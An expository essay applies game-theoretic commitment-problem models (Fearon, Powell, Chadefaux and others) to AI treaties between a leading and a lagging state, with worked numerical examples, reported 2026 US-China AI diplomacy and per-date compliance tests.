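# Credible commitment in treaties between a leading and a lagging nation

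## What the commitment problem is and where it arises

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both gain from a deal, but one cannot convince the other that it will keep its part later. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states sometimes fight, or race to arm, when some treaty would have left both better off. Suppose one state is ahead of another in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and offers it a fifth of whatever wealth the technology brings if it stops racing. The other state signs, moves its engineers to other work and waits. Three years later, the state ahead has systems that its partner can neither match nor threaten, and the first large payment is due. It can now refuse to pay with little consequence, because it no longer needs its partner's consent to anything. The partner could have foreseen this on the day of signing, and if it had, it would probably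 not have signed.

The leader is the state ahead in the capability that a treaty concerns, and the lagging state is the one behind (some papers call it the laggard or the follower). The gap is the distance between them, which may widen, stay the same or narrow while the treaty runs. A state's fallback value is what it expects to get if there is no deal and it fights or races. In the example, the lagging state's fallback value fell while it was keeping its word.

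No court can enforce a treaty between states the way a domestic court enforces a contract between firms, by seizing the assets of whichever firm breaks it. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and if the loser ignores the judgment, the winner can only turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. States keep their treaties mostly because a state that breaks one may lose trade, allies and future treaties.

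A promise is therefore credible only if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Reinhard Selten, a German economist, gave this idea a formal test in 1965, which game theorists call subgame perfection. An analyst draws the dealings as a tree of moves and works backward from the end. At each point, the analyst asks what the party whose turn it is would choose, given what it has at stake then, and rules out every promise or threat that relies on its choosing something worse for itself. The leader's offer of a fifth fails this test. It fails even if the offer is sincere, because the government that makes it in the first year may have a successor in the third.

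Failing the same test at one date can undo a whole sequence of exchanges. If both sides know that the leader will stop paying in year three, the lagging state has no reason to hold back in year two. The leader foresees that and has no reason to pay in year two either, and so on back to the day of signing, a process called unravelling. To prevent it, the leader must expect to do at least as well by keeping the treaty as by breaking it at every date. The compliance condition at date *t* is therefore *K(t) ≥ B(t)*, where *K* is what the leader expects from then on if it complies and *B* is what it expects if it does not.

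### Fearon's statement of the problem

James Fearon, an American political scientist, put the problem in its standard form in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). He began from a puzzle. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should always be some division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting. He found two main reasons why rational governments might still miss it: each has private information about its strength and resolve, with a motive to misrepresent it, or one of them cannot commit itself to the division. (He considered a third, that some goods cannot be divided, and thought it less convincing, because states can usually trade across issues.)

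A small example based on Fearon's model shows how a commitment problem alone can cause a war. Two states divide a good worth 1 each year. Both value a share next year at 0.9 times the same share this year, so holding the whole good forever is worth 10. A war would settle ownership permanently. The leader would win it with probability 0.5 now and 0.6 from next year on, and fighting would reduce the lagging state's payoff by 2.

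If the lagging state fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If it waits, fighting next year would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so the leader, which makes the offers, will offer it just 2. Even if the leader gives away the entire good this year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so the lagging state attacks. Both states would do better under a permanent split of 60 to 40 in the leader's favour, worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the lagging state, than by fighting today. The split fails because both know that the leader could insist on 80 per cent next year.

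In general, no concession this year will prevent an attack when *δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²*, where *p₁* and *p₂* are the leader's chances of victory now and later, *δ* is the weight on next year and *c* is the lagging state's cost of war. Robert Powell later generalised the result to many kinds of shifting power. A preventive war is one begun now to avoid bargaining from a weaker position later. Here, a shift of ten percentage points in the odds was enough to cause one, even though nobody was mistaken or lying.

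### Unknown intentions, unbound conduct, secret cheating

Public debate about whether a rival "can be trusted" tends to confuse three problems that need different remedies. One is not knowing what the other side wants or can do. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs, so a lagging state may misjudge both how far behind it is and what the leader plans. Better information helps with this problem, but it would not have helped in the example above, where the lagging state knew everything.

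The commitment problem, strictly speaking, is that a nation cannot bind its own future conduct. The leader may honestly intend to share and still be unable to prove that it will want to share in three years. A remedy has to change what the leader would gain by breaking its word, or what it will be able to do. A foreclosure guarantee is a step taken now that makes a later hostile act very hard or impossible.

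When a state secretly breaks a treaty while claiming to comply, the problem is detection. Inspectors can help if they find the breach within the response window, which is the time a state has to act before the breach cannot be undone. But inspection does not help when the leading state openly stops paying, because the lagging state already knows that the money has not arrived.

A government can renege, meaning stop performing agreed terms, without openly breaching a treaty. It can withdraw lawfully. Arms control treaties commonly let a party leave at a few months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It can also stay in and demand new terms, on the understanding that it will leave if refused. The legal differences between breach, withdrawal and forced renegotiation matter a great deal, but the result for the lagging state may be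 identical. A treaty designed to guard only against breach leaves open the other two routes, which are less damaging to the leader. Forced renegotiation is probably the most worrying of the three, because the leader gets most of what a breach would have brought while keeping its reputation for honouring agreements.

### Why advanced AI sharpens the problem

The balance of power between states usually shifts over decades, as economies and populations grow. AI could shift it faster because AI systems can help build their successors, so the state with the better system also improves its AI faster.

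Whether a lead compounds in this way depends on the returns to research. Suppose both states follow the same path, one some months behind the other, and neither copies the other. If capability grows in proportion to its present level, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier, the ratio grows without limit, even though the lag in months stays the same. With diminishing returns, the ratio falls towards one and the two states end up nearly level. Copying would bring them level sooner. A treaty designer's choice among these assumptions therefore determines much of their conclusion about what the leader will later be able to demand.

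The extreme case of a widening lead is a decisive strategic advantage, a term Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead so large that no other state, or group of states, can constrain its holder. A state might reach it by outgrowing the rest of the world economically, inventing new weapons, or becoming able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can retaliate with them. The prospect of future dealings would then no longer give the leader a reason to keep its promises, because angering a partner would do it no harm. Every promise it had made beforehand would depend on its goodwill.

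Researchers disagree about whether any state could get that far. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the possibility seriously enough to expect states to sabotage a rival's project rather than let it finish. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the underlying view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish capability from power and expect AI's effects to spread over decades, only as fast as organisations can absorb the technology. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, raise a narrower doubt about whether AI could strip a nuclear-armed state of its ability to strike back.

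The nuclear doubt matters more for treaty design, as the earlier example shows. If the odds of winning a war remain even, but there is a chance *q* that the leader gains a decisive advantage next year and leaves the lagging state nothing, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (1 − *q*) × 3. This falls below the 3 to be had from fighting now once *q* passes about 26 per cent, so a lagging state that sees roughly a one-in-four chance of such an advantage has reason to fight now. If the cost of war rises from 2 to 4, however, fighting now is worth only 1, which waiting always matches if the leader concedes this year's good. The cost of war is very high between states whose arsenals can survive a first strike, so preventive war between them looks unlikely. Racing and sabotage cost far less, and nuclear deterrence does much less to rule them out.

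If the sceptics are right, the commitment problem does not arise in its most violent form, but its other forms remain. A leader that gains ten points of bargaining power can still rewrite a treaty.

### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other and, orally, to keep humans in charge of military decisions. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The Chinese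 commerce ministry described the first round of talks as part of the existing trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

An incident channel depends little on credible commitment, because each side wants to hear about the other's runaway AI system before mistaking the damage for an attack, and each benefits from being believed when it gives such a warning itself. The obstacles are practical. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government-funded broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects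 sensitive information.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the US and China "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. He still expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists among the new sources of friction. Xi and Trump met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control.

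Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and he insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also argued in the interview that US laboratories had to keep their lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have yet to settle which operations count as major, so it would be hard to say what would break the understanding.

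Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about what the guardrails would contain, when they would start or how the two countries would apply them. At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, read the American position as an attempt to manage risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage. A leading state would want such an arrangement, but a lagging state has reason to ask what the joint management will be worth once that advantage has grown.

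In Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi that there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that Trump has two years left in office, so by its own terms the assurance lasts at most that long.

The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and the presidents were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The accompanying trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports Washington's complaint that Beijing has not kept its commitment to ease supplies of rare earths, the metals that many electronics makers need. China leads in rare earths, so here the United States is the one that doubts whether a promise will be kept. A state that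 lags in AI may thus hold something that the leader in AI still needs, at least until the leader finds another supplier.

How far China lags is partly a matter of judgement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any cooperation. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the gap in AI models with a composite index of benchmark results. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. The figure predates the models of the following summer and autumn, and it covers only released models, so it may miss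 what laboratories in either country keep private.

How far a lagging state trails in capability depends on how fast capability is growing, as well as on the lag in time. If capability doubles every seven months, a leader seven months ahead is twice as capable as the lagging state. If the doubling time falls to three and a half months, the same seven-month lead makes it four times as capable.

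## Estimating what the leader can demand as the gap widens

A leader can demand anything that the lagging state would rather give up than fight over. To estimate the most the leader can demand, an analyst needs the lagging state's fallback value now and in each later year. Fearon's bargaining model shows how to calculate that value, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general test for when bargaining must fail.

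As in the earlier example, two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and a war gives all of it to the winner permanently. Every year one state proposes a split, and the other accepts it or fights. The leader would win a war in year *t* with probability *p(t)*, and both governments know how this probability will change over time. A war reduces each side's payoff by *c*, and both sides value next year's benefit at *δ* times this year's. An agreed split holds only for the current year, because the stronger state can always make a new proposal and back it with a threat.

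With *δ* at 0.9, the whole benefit forever is again worth 10, so the lagging state's fallback value is *L(t) = 10[1 − p(t)] − c*. If war would do it damage worth 2 and the leader would win with probability 0.6, this value is 4 − 2 = 2, equivalent to 0.2 a year forever. A leader that writes every proposal has no reason to offer more, so it can demand 0.8 a year. This share is larger than its 0.6 chance of victory because the lagging state will accept less to avoid the damage of a war.

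Each percentage point added to the leader's chance of winning a war lets it demand another percentage point of the benefit. At 65 per cent, it has to leave the lagging state only 0.15 a year. At 75 per cent that falls to 0.05, and at 80 per cent to nothing, because the lagging state would then expect to lose as much by fighting as it would gain.

War is only one possible fallback. Powell allows for any use of power that secures a share of future benefits at some loss, and his examples include coups and civil wars. An analyst of a technology treaty could treat racing or sabotage as the fallback. Either would probably harm the lagging state less than a war, though it might also secure a smaller share.

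### When no payment is large enough

These figures assume that the odds stay constant. If the leader is about to grow stronger, the lagging state compares fighting today with accepting a payment today and having a weaker fallback from next year. To keep the peace, this year's payment must be at least *L(t) − δL(t+1)*.

Suppose the leader's chance of winning will rise once, from 60 to 65 per cent, and then stay there. The lagging state's fallback will drop from 2 to 1.5, so it needs 2 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65 this year. Of this, 0.2 is its ordinary share and 0.45 is compensation for the drop in its fallback. The leader can provide this much because it can give up to the whole of this year's benefit.

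If the leader's chance of winning will rise to 75 per cent, the lagging state's fallback next year is only 0.5. Even if it receives the entire benefit this year, it gets 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, which is less than the 2 it gets from fighting, so it fights. For the entire benefit to match fighting, 1 + 0.9 × *L(t+1)* must equal 2, which requires a fallback next year of about 1.11 and corresponds to a 68.9 per cent chance that the leader wins. If the leader's chance rises by nine points in one year, even the entire benefit is therefore slightly too little to prevent a fight.

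The 69 per cent limit depends on who makes the offers. In the example, the leader makes them and keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. Powell analyses this arrangement in a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. In his 2006 article, he looks for a stricter condition that guarantees a war however the two states bargain.

To derive it, he asks what is the most that the lagging state could be credibly promised. The leader can hand over all of this year's benefit. From next year it can promise everything except its own fallback value, *A(t+1)*, because it would never accept less than it could get by fighting. The best credible package is therefore worth *1 + δ[10 − A(t+1)]*. If the lagging state can get more than that by fighting now, no deal will hold. Since 1 + 0.9 × 10 is again 10, the condition can be rearranged as

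*δA(t+1) − A(t) > 10 − [A(t) + L(t)]*.

The left side measures how fast the leader's power is growing. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains of the total after each state receives its fallback value. War is certain when the growth in power exceeds the surplus.

In the worked example, this condition never holds. At 60 per cent the leader's fallback is 6 − 2 = 4 and the lagging state's is 2, so the surplus is 4. Even if the leader were certain to win a war next year, its fallback would rise only to 8, and 0.9 × 8 − 4 is 3.2, which is less than the surplus. The lagging state therefore fights over a jump to 75 per cent only because it expects the leader to keep the whole surplus afterwards. If it could count on half, its position next year would be worth 2.5 instead of 0.5, and the leader could easily offer it enough to prevent a war. The limit would move from 69 per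 cent to about 89.

Powell finds an even sharper contrast when states care almost as much about the future as the present. Suppose war destroys a fifth of what there is to divide. Only a sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points is sure to cause a war if the state losing ground makes the offers, but a jump of almost any size can cause one if the state gaining ground makes them.

A treaty could therefore make a widening gap safer by giving the lagging state a say in setting later terms, for instance through an arbitrator or a fixed formula. This helps only if the leader will still respect the procedure once it is strong enough to ignore it, so the procedure needs as much protection as the surplus it divides.

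What the leader can offer in return also matters. In the example it can draw only on this year's benefit, and Powell notes that bargaining is more likely to fail in years when there is less to hand over. This is a problem for a treaty about a technology whose gains lie mostly in the future, because the leader may have little to offer when the lagging state most needs compensation.

Borrowing is one way round this. In *War with Sovereign Debt*, Krainin, Ramsay and Wang describe the rising state as short of cash but not insolvent. In one of their examples, a rising state could borrow against future income to raise about nine times what it has available now. In the jump to 75 per cent, the leader is 0.55 short this year. At an interest rate that matches the discount factor, it could borrow that amount and repay 0.61 next year out of a share of 0.95.

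In Krainin and colleagues' model, credit does not prevent every war. Interest may make the loan too expensive, and lenders hesitate when the state might fail to grow and then be unable to repay. The researchers therefore find that an unlikely but extreme shift in power, such as one from a nuclear weapons programme, is more dangerous than a likely, moderate one with the same expected size. They also assume that the borrower repays whenever it can. Lenders might doubt that a leader nobody could punish would repay, and the loan would then have the same commitment problem as the treaty.

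### How a slow shift lets the leader take everything

If the same change in the odds happens gradually, the leader can compensate the lagging nation for it in stages. In the table, the leader's chance of winning rises by five points a year, from 60 to 80 per cent, and then stays there.

| Year | Leader's chance of winning | Lagging state's fallback value | Lagging state's share this year | Leader's share this year |
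|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 70% | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 onwards | 80% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The lagging state never has a reason to fight. Its four payments, discounted to the first year, add up to exactly 2, which is what it would have gained from a war at the start. Yet from the fifth year it receives nothing and can do nothing about it. If the same twenty points had come in a single year, it would have needed a payment of 2 at once, but the leader would have had only 1 to give, so the lagging state would have fought.

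Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, use the familiar term "salami tactics" for this sort of extraction, in which a rising state takes many small concessions without ever provoking a war. The table also shows why a treaty's early years are a poor guide to its later ones. In the first year the lagging state receives more than three times the 0.2 that its fallback would earn it if the odds were stable. An observer could mistake this for generosity, but the leader is compensating the lagging state for a position it will soon lose.

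A lagging state that wants something left at the end has to save or invest the early payments, or insist on terms that outlast its bargaining power. The model leaves out saving. It also treats an early benefit as a full substitute for a late one, though a government worried about its country's survival probably would not.

The danger of war is greatest while the lagging state still has a good deal to fight for. Once its fallback is worth no more than one year's benefit, which here happens at 70 per cent, the leader can always offer it enough to prevent an attack, however fast the odds move. Raising the cost of war from 2 to 3 has a similar effect, since no jump from 60 per cent would then make the lagging state attack.

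Whether a shift counts as fast depends on how much the leader can pay during it. In the example, the leader can afford a five-point shift over a year, but not in a month unless it has reserves or credit. A month brings only about a twelfth of the year's benefit, while the lagging state still loses half a year's worth. An analyst should therefore look for sudden advances as well as estimate the average rate at which the gap widens.

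A gap that has stopped widening can still lead to war if keeping the peace is expensive. Most versions of the model ignore the cost of armaments. Powell adds it and finds that when both states weigh the future heavily, at least one will prefer to fight if war would destroy less than they jointly spend on deterring each other. If they spend a quarter of their combined income on arms, for instance, at least one will prefer a war that would destroy only a fifth of it. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. A treaty that fixes the balance between the two sides but leaves both paying for an arms race does not remove this motive.

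### When the thing being divided is itself a source of power

This section has so far assumed that the leader grows stronger for reasons outside the treaty. But a concession can itself change each side's chances in a war. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the war of 1967, where holding the ground would help either side in a later fight. One might expect a state to refuse the first such concession, because each one makes the next harder to resist.

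Fearon showed in an unpublished 1996 paper, which Powell describes in detail, that this expectation is often wrong. In his model, one state proposes a new division of territory each year, and its chance of winning a war depends on how much it already holds. If small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, the states never fight. The proposer always asks for just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between giving way and fighting.

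With the numbers above, suppose the leader starts with 60 per cent of the territory and its chance of winning each year equals the share it held the year before. If the lagging state fights, it expects 2. If it concedes two percentage points, it keeps 0.38 this year and has a fallback of 1.8 next year, which together are also worth 2 (0.38 + 0.9 × 1.8). The leader therefore asks for two points, and the lagging state concedes them.

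The next year the leader asks for two more points. After ten years it holds 80 per cent. By then the lagging state's fallback is zero, so the leader can take the rest in one demand. Each two-point concession is worth 0.2 over the long run, which is exactly what the lagging state saves by putting off for one more year a war that costs it 2, so the leader takes the savings from delay each year.

Sudden gains in strength change the result. A river or a mountain pass may give whoever takes it a large military advantage, even if the land itself is small, so the lagging state may fight to keep it. If the leader does better from what it already holds than it would from a war, it will stop at the river or pass, and there is no war. War comes if the leader, at that point, would both rather fight than accept the present division and have to go past the river or pass to gain enough to satisfy it.

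This gives treaty drafters a reason to work out which items under negotiation shift the odds gradually and which shift them all at once. A lagging state can lose the first kind through a long series of amendments that each look reasonable. With the second kind, it has a clear point at which to refuse, but refusing may start a war.

### Are real shifts large enough?

In a later survey, Powell expresses doubts about his own mechanism. It requires the shift in power to exceed the whole surplus from peace, which seems a demanding condition. States also choose how much to spend on arms, so one that sees the odds moving against it can often spend more and slow the change. He concludes that researchers need to explain where large, rapid shifts come from before relying on them to explain wars.

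The best statistical support comes from American state politics. The political scientist Rui de Figueiredo studied why states give their governors a line-item veto, the power to strike individual items out of a budget. He found evidence that parties with only a temporary hold on a legislature use this power to protect their policies from the next majority. Powell warns that the finding may not apply to armed rivals. In a legislature, a few seats can move the majority and with it nearly all the power, but relations between armed rivals have no such rule.

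For civil wars, he cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 conflicts drawn at random from 139 that had begun since 1945. Changes in foreign support for one side often accompanied the end of the fighting, and most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. Outside support is therefore a plausible source of sudden shifts. A lagging state may face the same risk if its position in a treaty depends on an ally or foreign supplier that could withdraw its support.

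### Could the leader bargain away its own advantage?

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) raises the more basic objection that the leader should offer to grow less if both states can see that its growth will cause a war. It could cancel a weapons programme, move troops back from a border or give up territory. Its later promises would then be credible because it would lack the strength to break them.

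He adds this option to a two-period model. In each period, the states divide the benefit and a stock of military resources, which determines the odds of winning in the next period. With this option, no equilibrium of the model ends in war, however large the shift would otherwise have been.

The worked example shows why a leader might agree. A jump to 75 per cent provokes a war, which is worth 4 to the leader. Suppose instead that the leader gives up enough capability to reach only 65 per cent and gives the lagging state 0.65 this year. It keeps 0.35 now and 0.85 a year afterwards, which comes to 8. Staying at 60 per cent and keeping 0.8 a year is also worth 8. The lagging state demands the same total of 2 in either case, so the leader gains nothing from extra strength that it has to compensate the lagging state for in advance. But by giving up the last ten points, it avoids the war and gets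 8 instead of 4.

Chadefaux lists cases in which states seem to have reasoned like this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held his navy to about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States accepted limits on a fleet that was overtaking Britain's, in a bargain that scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put coal and steel, on which war production depended, under a common authority so that Germany could recover without alarming France. He adds that many such bargains leave no trace, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never start the programme.

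The objection holds if the gap is bound to widen, but a treaty can limit the leader's growth as well as divide the proceeds. In the model, the leader should prefer such a limit to a war. This result requires that the leader can hand over its strength, that the transfer lasts until the next round of bargaining, and that nothing outside the bargain makes the leader stronger in the meantime.

The first of these requirements is doubtful where power rests on knowledge, training or experience. Chadefaux accepts that a state cannot hand these over, but replies that they count for little without material resources, so a state can offset an advantage in skill by giving up more equipment. His suggested formula multiplies material and immaterial capability, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the two matter equally, a state that doubles its know-how can return to its old strength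 by halving its equipment. If material resources carry a quarter of the total weight, it has to cut them to an eighth. If a treaty limited computing hardware while both sides kept improving their algorithms, its limits would have to tighten every year to have the same effect.

Some capabilities also cannot be divided into small concessions. As Chadefaux points out, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, so the rising state may have to choose between a concession too small to reassure its rival and one so large that the rising state becomes the vulnerable party.

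States also cannot always separate strength from wealth. If economic growth produces both, a leader can reassure its rival only by staying poorer, and he doubts that China would hold back its economy to calm its neighbours. He returns to Fearon's 1996 model to study this case. In this version, the states divide something that yields both income and strength, and one state cares more about the future than the other. War then becomes possible even without sudden jumps, because the declining state wants a large concession now to protect its later position and an impatient rising state will not grant it.

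Chadefaux speculates that autocrats are more patient than elected governments, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. He admits that nobody can observe patience directly, and he does not test the idea.

Other rivals, domestic opponents and successors further complicate the bargain. A leader that weakens itself to satisfy one rival is also weaker against every other. In Chadefaux's three-state model, this added vulnerability is enough to cause a war, although the model excludes alliances, which could change the result. At home, a government may face a severe backlash for giving up symbols of national strength. In 1930 an attacker tried to assassinate Prime Minister Hamaguchi of Japan, who had signed a naval agreement that the army and much of the right regarded as treason. And a successor who values weapons for their own sake may abandon the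 reductions.

A leader may be able to bargain away its advantage if that advantage consists of ships, which it can scrap in public and would need years to replace. If the advantage lies mainly in what its people know, a treaty can still slow the leader down, but the lagging state has to consider how quickly the leader could regain its lead.

### Does a large shift always mean war?

Leventoğlu and Slantchev object to the theory on different grounds, arguing that a good explanation of war should also explain how wars end. If two states fight because one cannot commit itself, the fighting must remove that problem before they can make peace. Destroying one side would remove it, but by their count 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. The basic model cannot explain how those 67 wars ended, because it treats war as a single lottery that eliminates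 the loser.

Their own model breaks war into a series of battles. Each state has a stock of resources, and the two bargain before every battle. Each battle uses up some of those resources and may cause one side to collapse. If one state attacks while the other holds back, only the state that held back can collapse. Holding back therefore gives the opponent a sudden advantage, just as a lagging state gives its growing rival an advantage by waiting.

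Whether the two sides fight depends on what would happen after a surprise attack. If the victim could credibly threaten a war long and damaging enough to wipe out the attacker's gain, neither would attack. A large, rapid shift in power is therefore not enough to cause war. But the threat is hard to believe, because both sides would prefer to settle early once the attack has happened, and an attacker who expects this has less to fear.

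Fighting can solve the commitment problem by using up what there is to win. In their model, war is certain as long as *p²(T − 1) + (1 − p)^T > 1*, where *p* is the chance that either side collapses in a given battle and *T* is the largest number of battles that their combined resources could support. If *p* is 0.3, the condition holds when *T* is 12 or more. Two states with enough resources for 15 battles would have to fight four of them before they could settle, even though both knew from the start how the war was likely to go. After those four battles, a surprise attack would no longer win enough to justify the risk of a fight to the finish.

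Much of this is compatible with Powell, who claimed that war follows when the shift exceeds the surplus from peace, not that a large shift is enough by itself to cause war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev describe their condition for war as analogous to his. They add that the size of the shift may depend on what the states do, and that the threat of a long war can keep the peace where a payment would fail.

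How much this helps a lagging state depends on the source of the leader's advantage. In the authors' model, the advantage comes from surprise and shrinks with each battle because less is left to seize. An advantage that comes from faster growth may survive the fighting, and a leader that continues its research during a war could end it further ahead. The authors expect their results to carry over to other kinds of shift because the mechanism is the same, but the model covers only surprise attacks.

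Their argument exposes a limitation of the worked example. The leader makes every offer in that example, so its own war cost of 2 does not affect how much it must concede, and the lagging state gains nothing from being able to hurt it. In a longer contest that ability could matter a great deal, provided the lagging state still has it, and is still willing to use it, after the gap has widened.

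## Testing whether the leader will comply at each date

After two rivals sign a treaty, the only penalty the leader faces for breaking it is often the harm the lagging state can inflict. Economists call such a deal self-enforcing. Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) gives the basic rule that a party keeps complying until the gain from stopping now exceeds the discounted value of continuing.

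When the gap is widening, both sides of that comparison change over time, so the rule needs dates. The leader complies at date *t* if

*g(t) ≤ δℓ(t+1) + δ²ℓ(t+2) + δ³ℓ(t+3) + …*

This is the compliance condition *K(t) ≥ B(t)*, rearranged. The term *g(t)* is what the leader gains in the period of the breach, before the lagging state can respond. Each *ℓ* is what the leader loses in a later period because the treaty has collapsed, minus the payments it no longer makes. As before, *δ* is the weight on next period relative to this one.

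The lagging state's condition has the same form:

*h(t) ≤ δm(t+1) + δ²m(t+2) + δ³m(t+3) + …*

Here *h(t)* is what the lagging state gains by secretly racing for one period while the leader still pays, and each *m* is what the treaty is worth to it in a later period, meaning the payments minus what it loses by holding back. An analyst has to work out the leader's condition first, because *m* should include only payments that the leader will want to make. The lagging state must also expect at least its fallback value from staying in the treaty, or it will leave.

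### A treaty that fails at date 3

Suppose a treaty promises the lagging state 0.2 of the benefit each period, but the leader could breach it and give only 0.05. The leader would gain 0.15 once from the breach. It would lose 0.8 per period from retaliation at date 0, and this loss halves every period as the gap widens. Losses begin in the period after the breach, and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the leader breaks the treaty at date 0, it loses 0.4 at date 1, 0.2 at date 2, 0.1 at date 3 and so on. After discounting, these losses are 0.36, 0.162, 0.073 and so on, each 0.45 times the one before, and they total 0.36 / 0.55, or about 0.65. Each period the leader waits before breaking the treaty halves this total.

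| Date of breach | Leader's gain | Discounted losses | Does the leader comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.16 | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.08 | No |

On the day of signing, the leader would lose more than four times what it would gain by breaking the treaty, so a reviewer who ran the test only then would approve it. At date 3, the leader still prefers the treaty to no treaty, since a collapse would leave it worse off in every later period. But it breaks the terms because what it can take now is worth more than those later losses.

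Even a leader that did not discount the future at all would expect to lose only 0.1 from a breach of this treaty at date 3, which is too little to deter it. If slower detection meant that the lagging state took two periods to respond instead of one, the leader would collect its gain twice and the test would fail earlier, at date 1.

A small but permanent loss would save the treaty. At a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of one-sixtieth of the benefit in every future period has a present value of 0.15, which is enough to deter the breach at any date. So a treaty designer may get more from a modest penalty that lasts as the gap widens than from a severe one that fades.

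### What a single test misses

Many published tests of whether an agreement is stable carry no dates. In Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, two states first bargain over terms and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Each state complies if

*rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]*,

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future, *Δ* is the time its partner takes to detect and answer a breach, *a* is what it earns by cheating unnoticed, *c* is what it loses per unit of time if cooperation ends, and *z* is its share of the deal.

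The formula shows why lopsided deals are harder to enforce. If *a* is 1.2 and *c* is 0.3, a state with half the benefit complies if *rΔ* is below 0.76. With a fifth of the benefit, its limit is 0.41, so the treaty can survive only about half the delay in detection. Fearon adds that a state which would suffer badly without a deal will accept a smaller share. But his model holds all these quantities constant, so a deal that passes the test at one date passes it at every date.

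Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a similar test for an agreement on AI development. They value mutual compliance at 1 and either losing a race or a catastrophe at 0. A state complies if *W(1 − P)Q < 1*, where *W* is the value of winning, *P* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first wins. With *W* at 1.5 and *P* at 0.1, which they consider reasonable, the agreement holds while *Q* is below 0.74.

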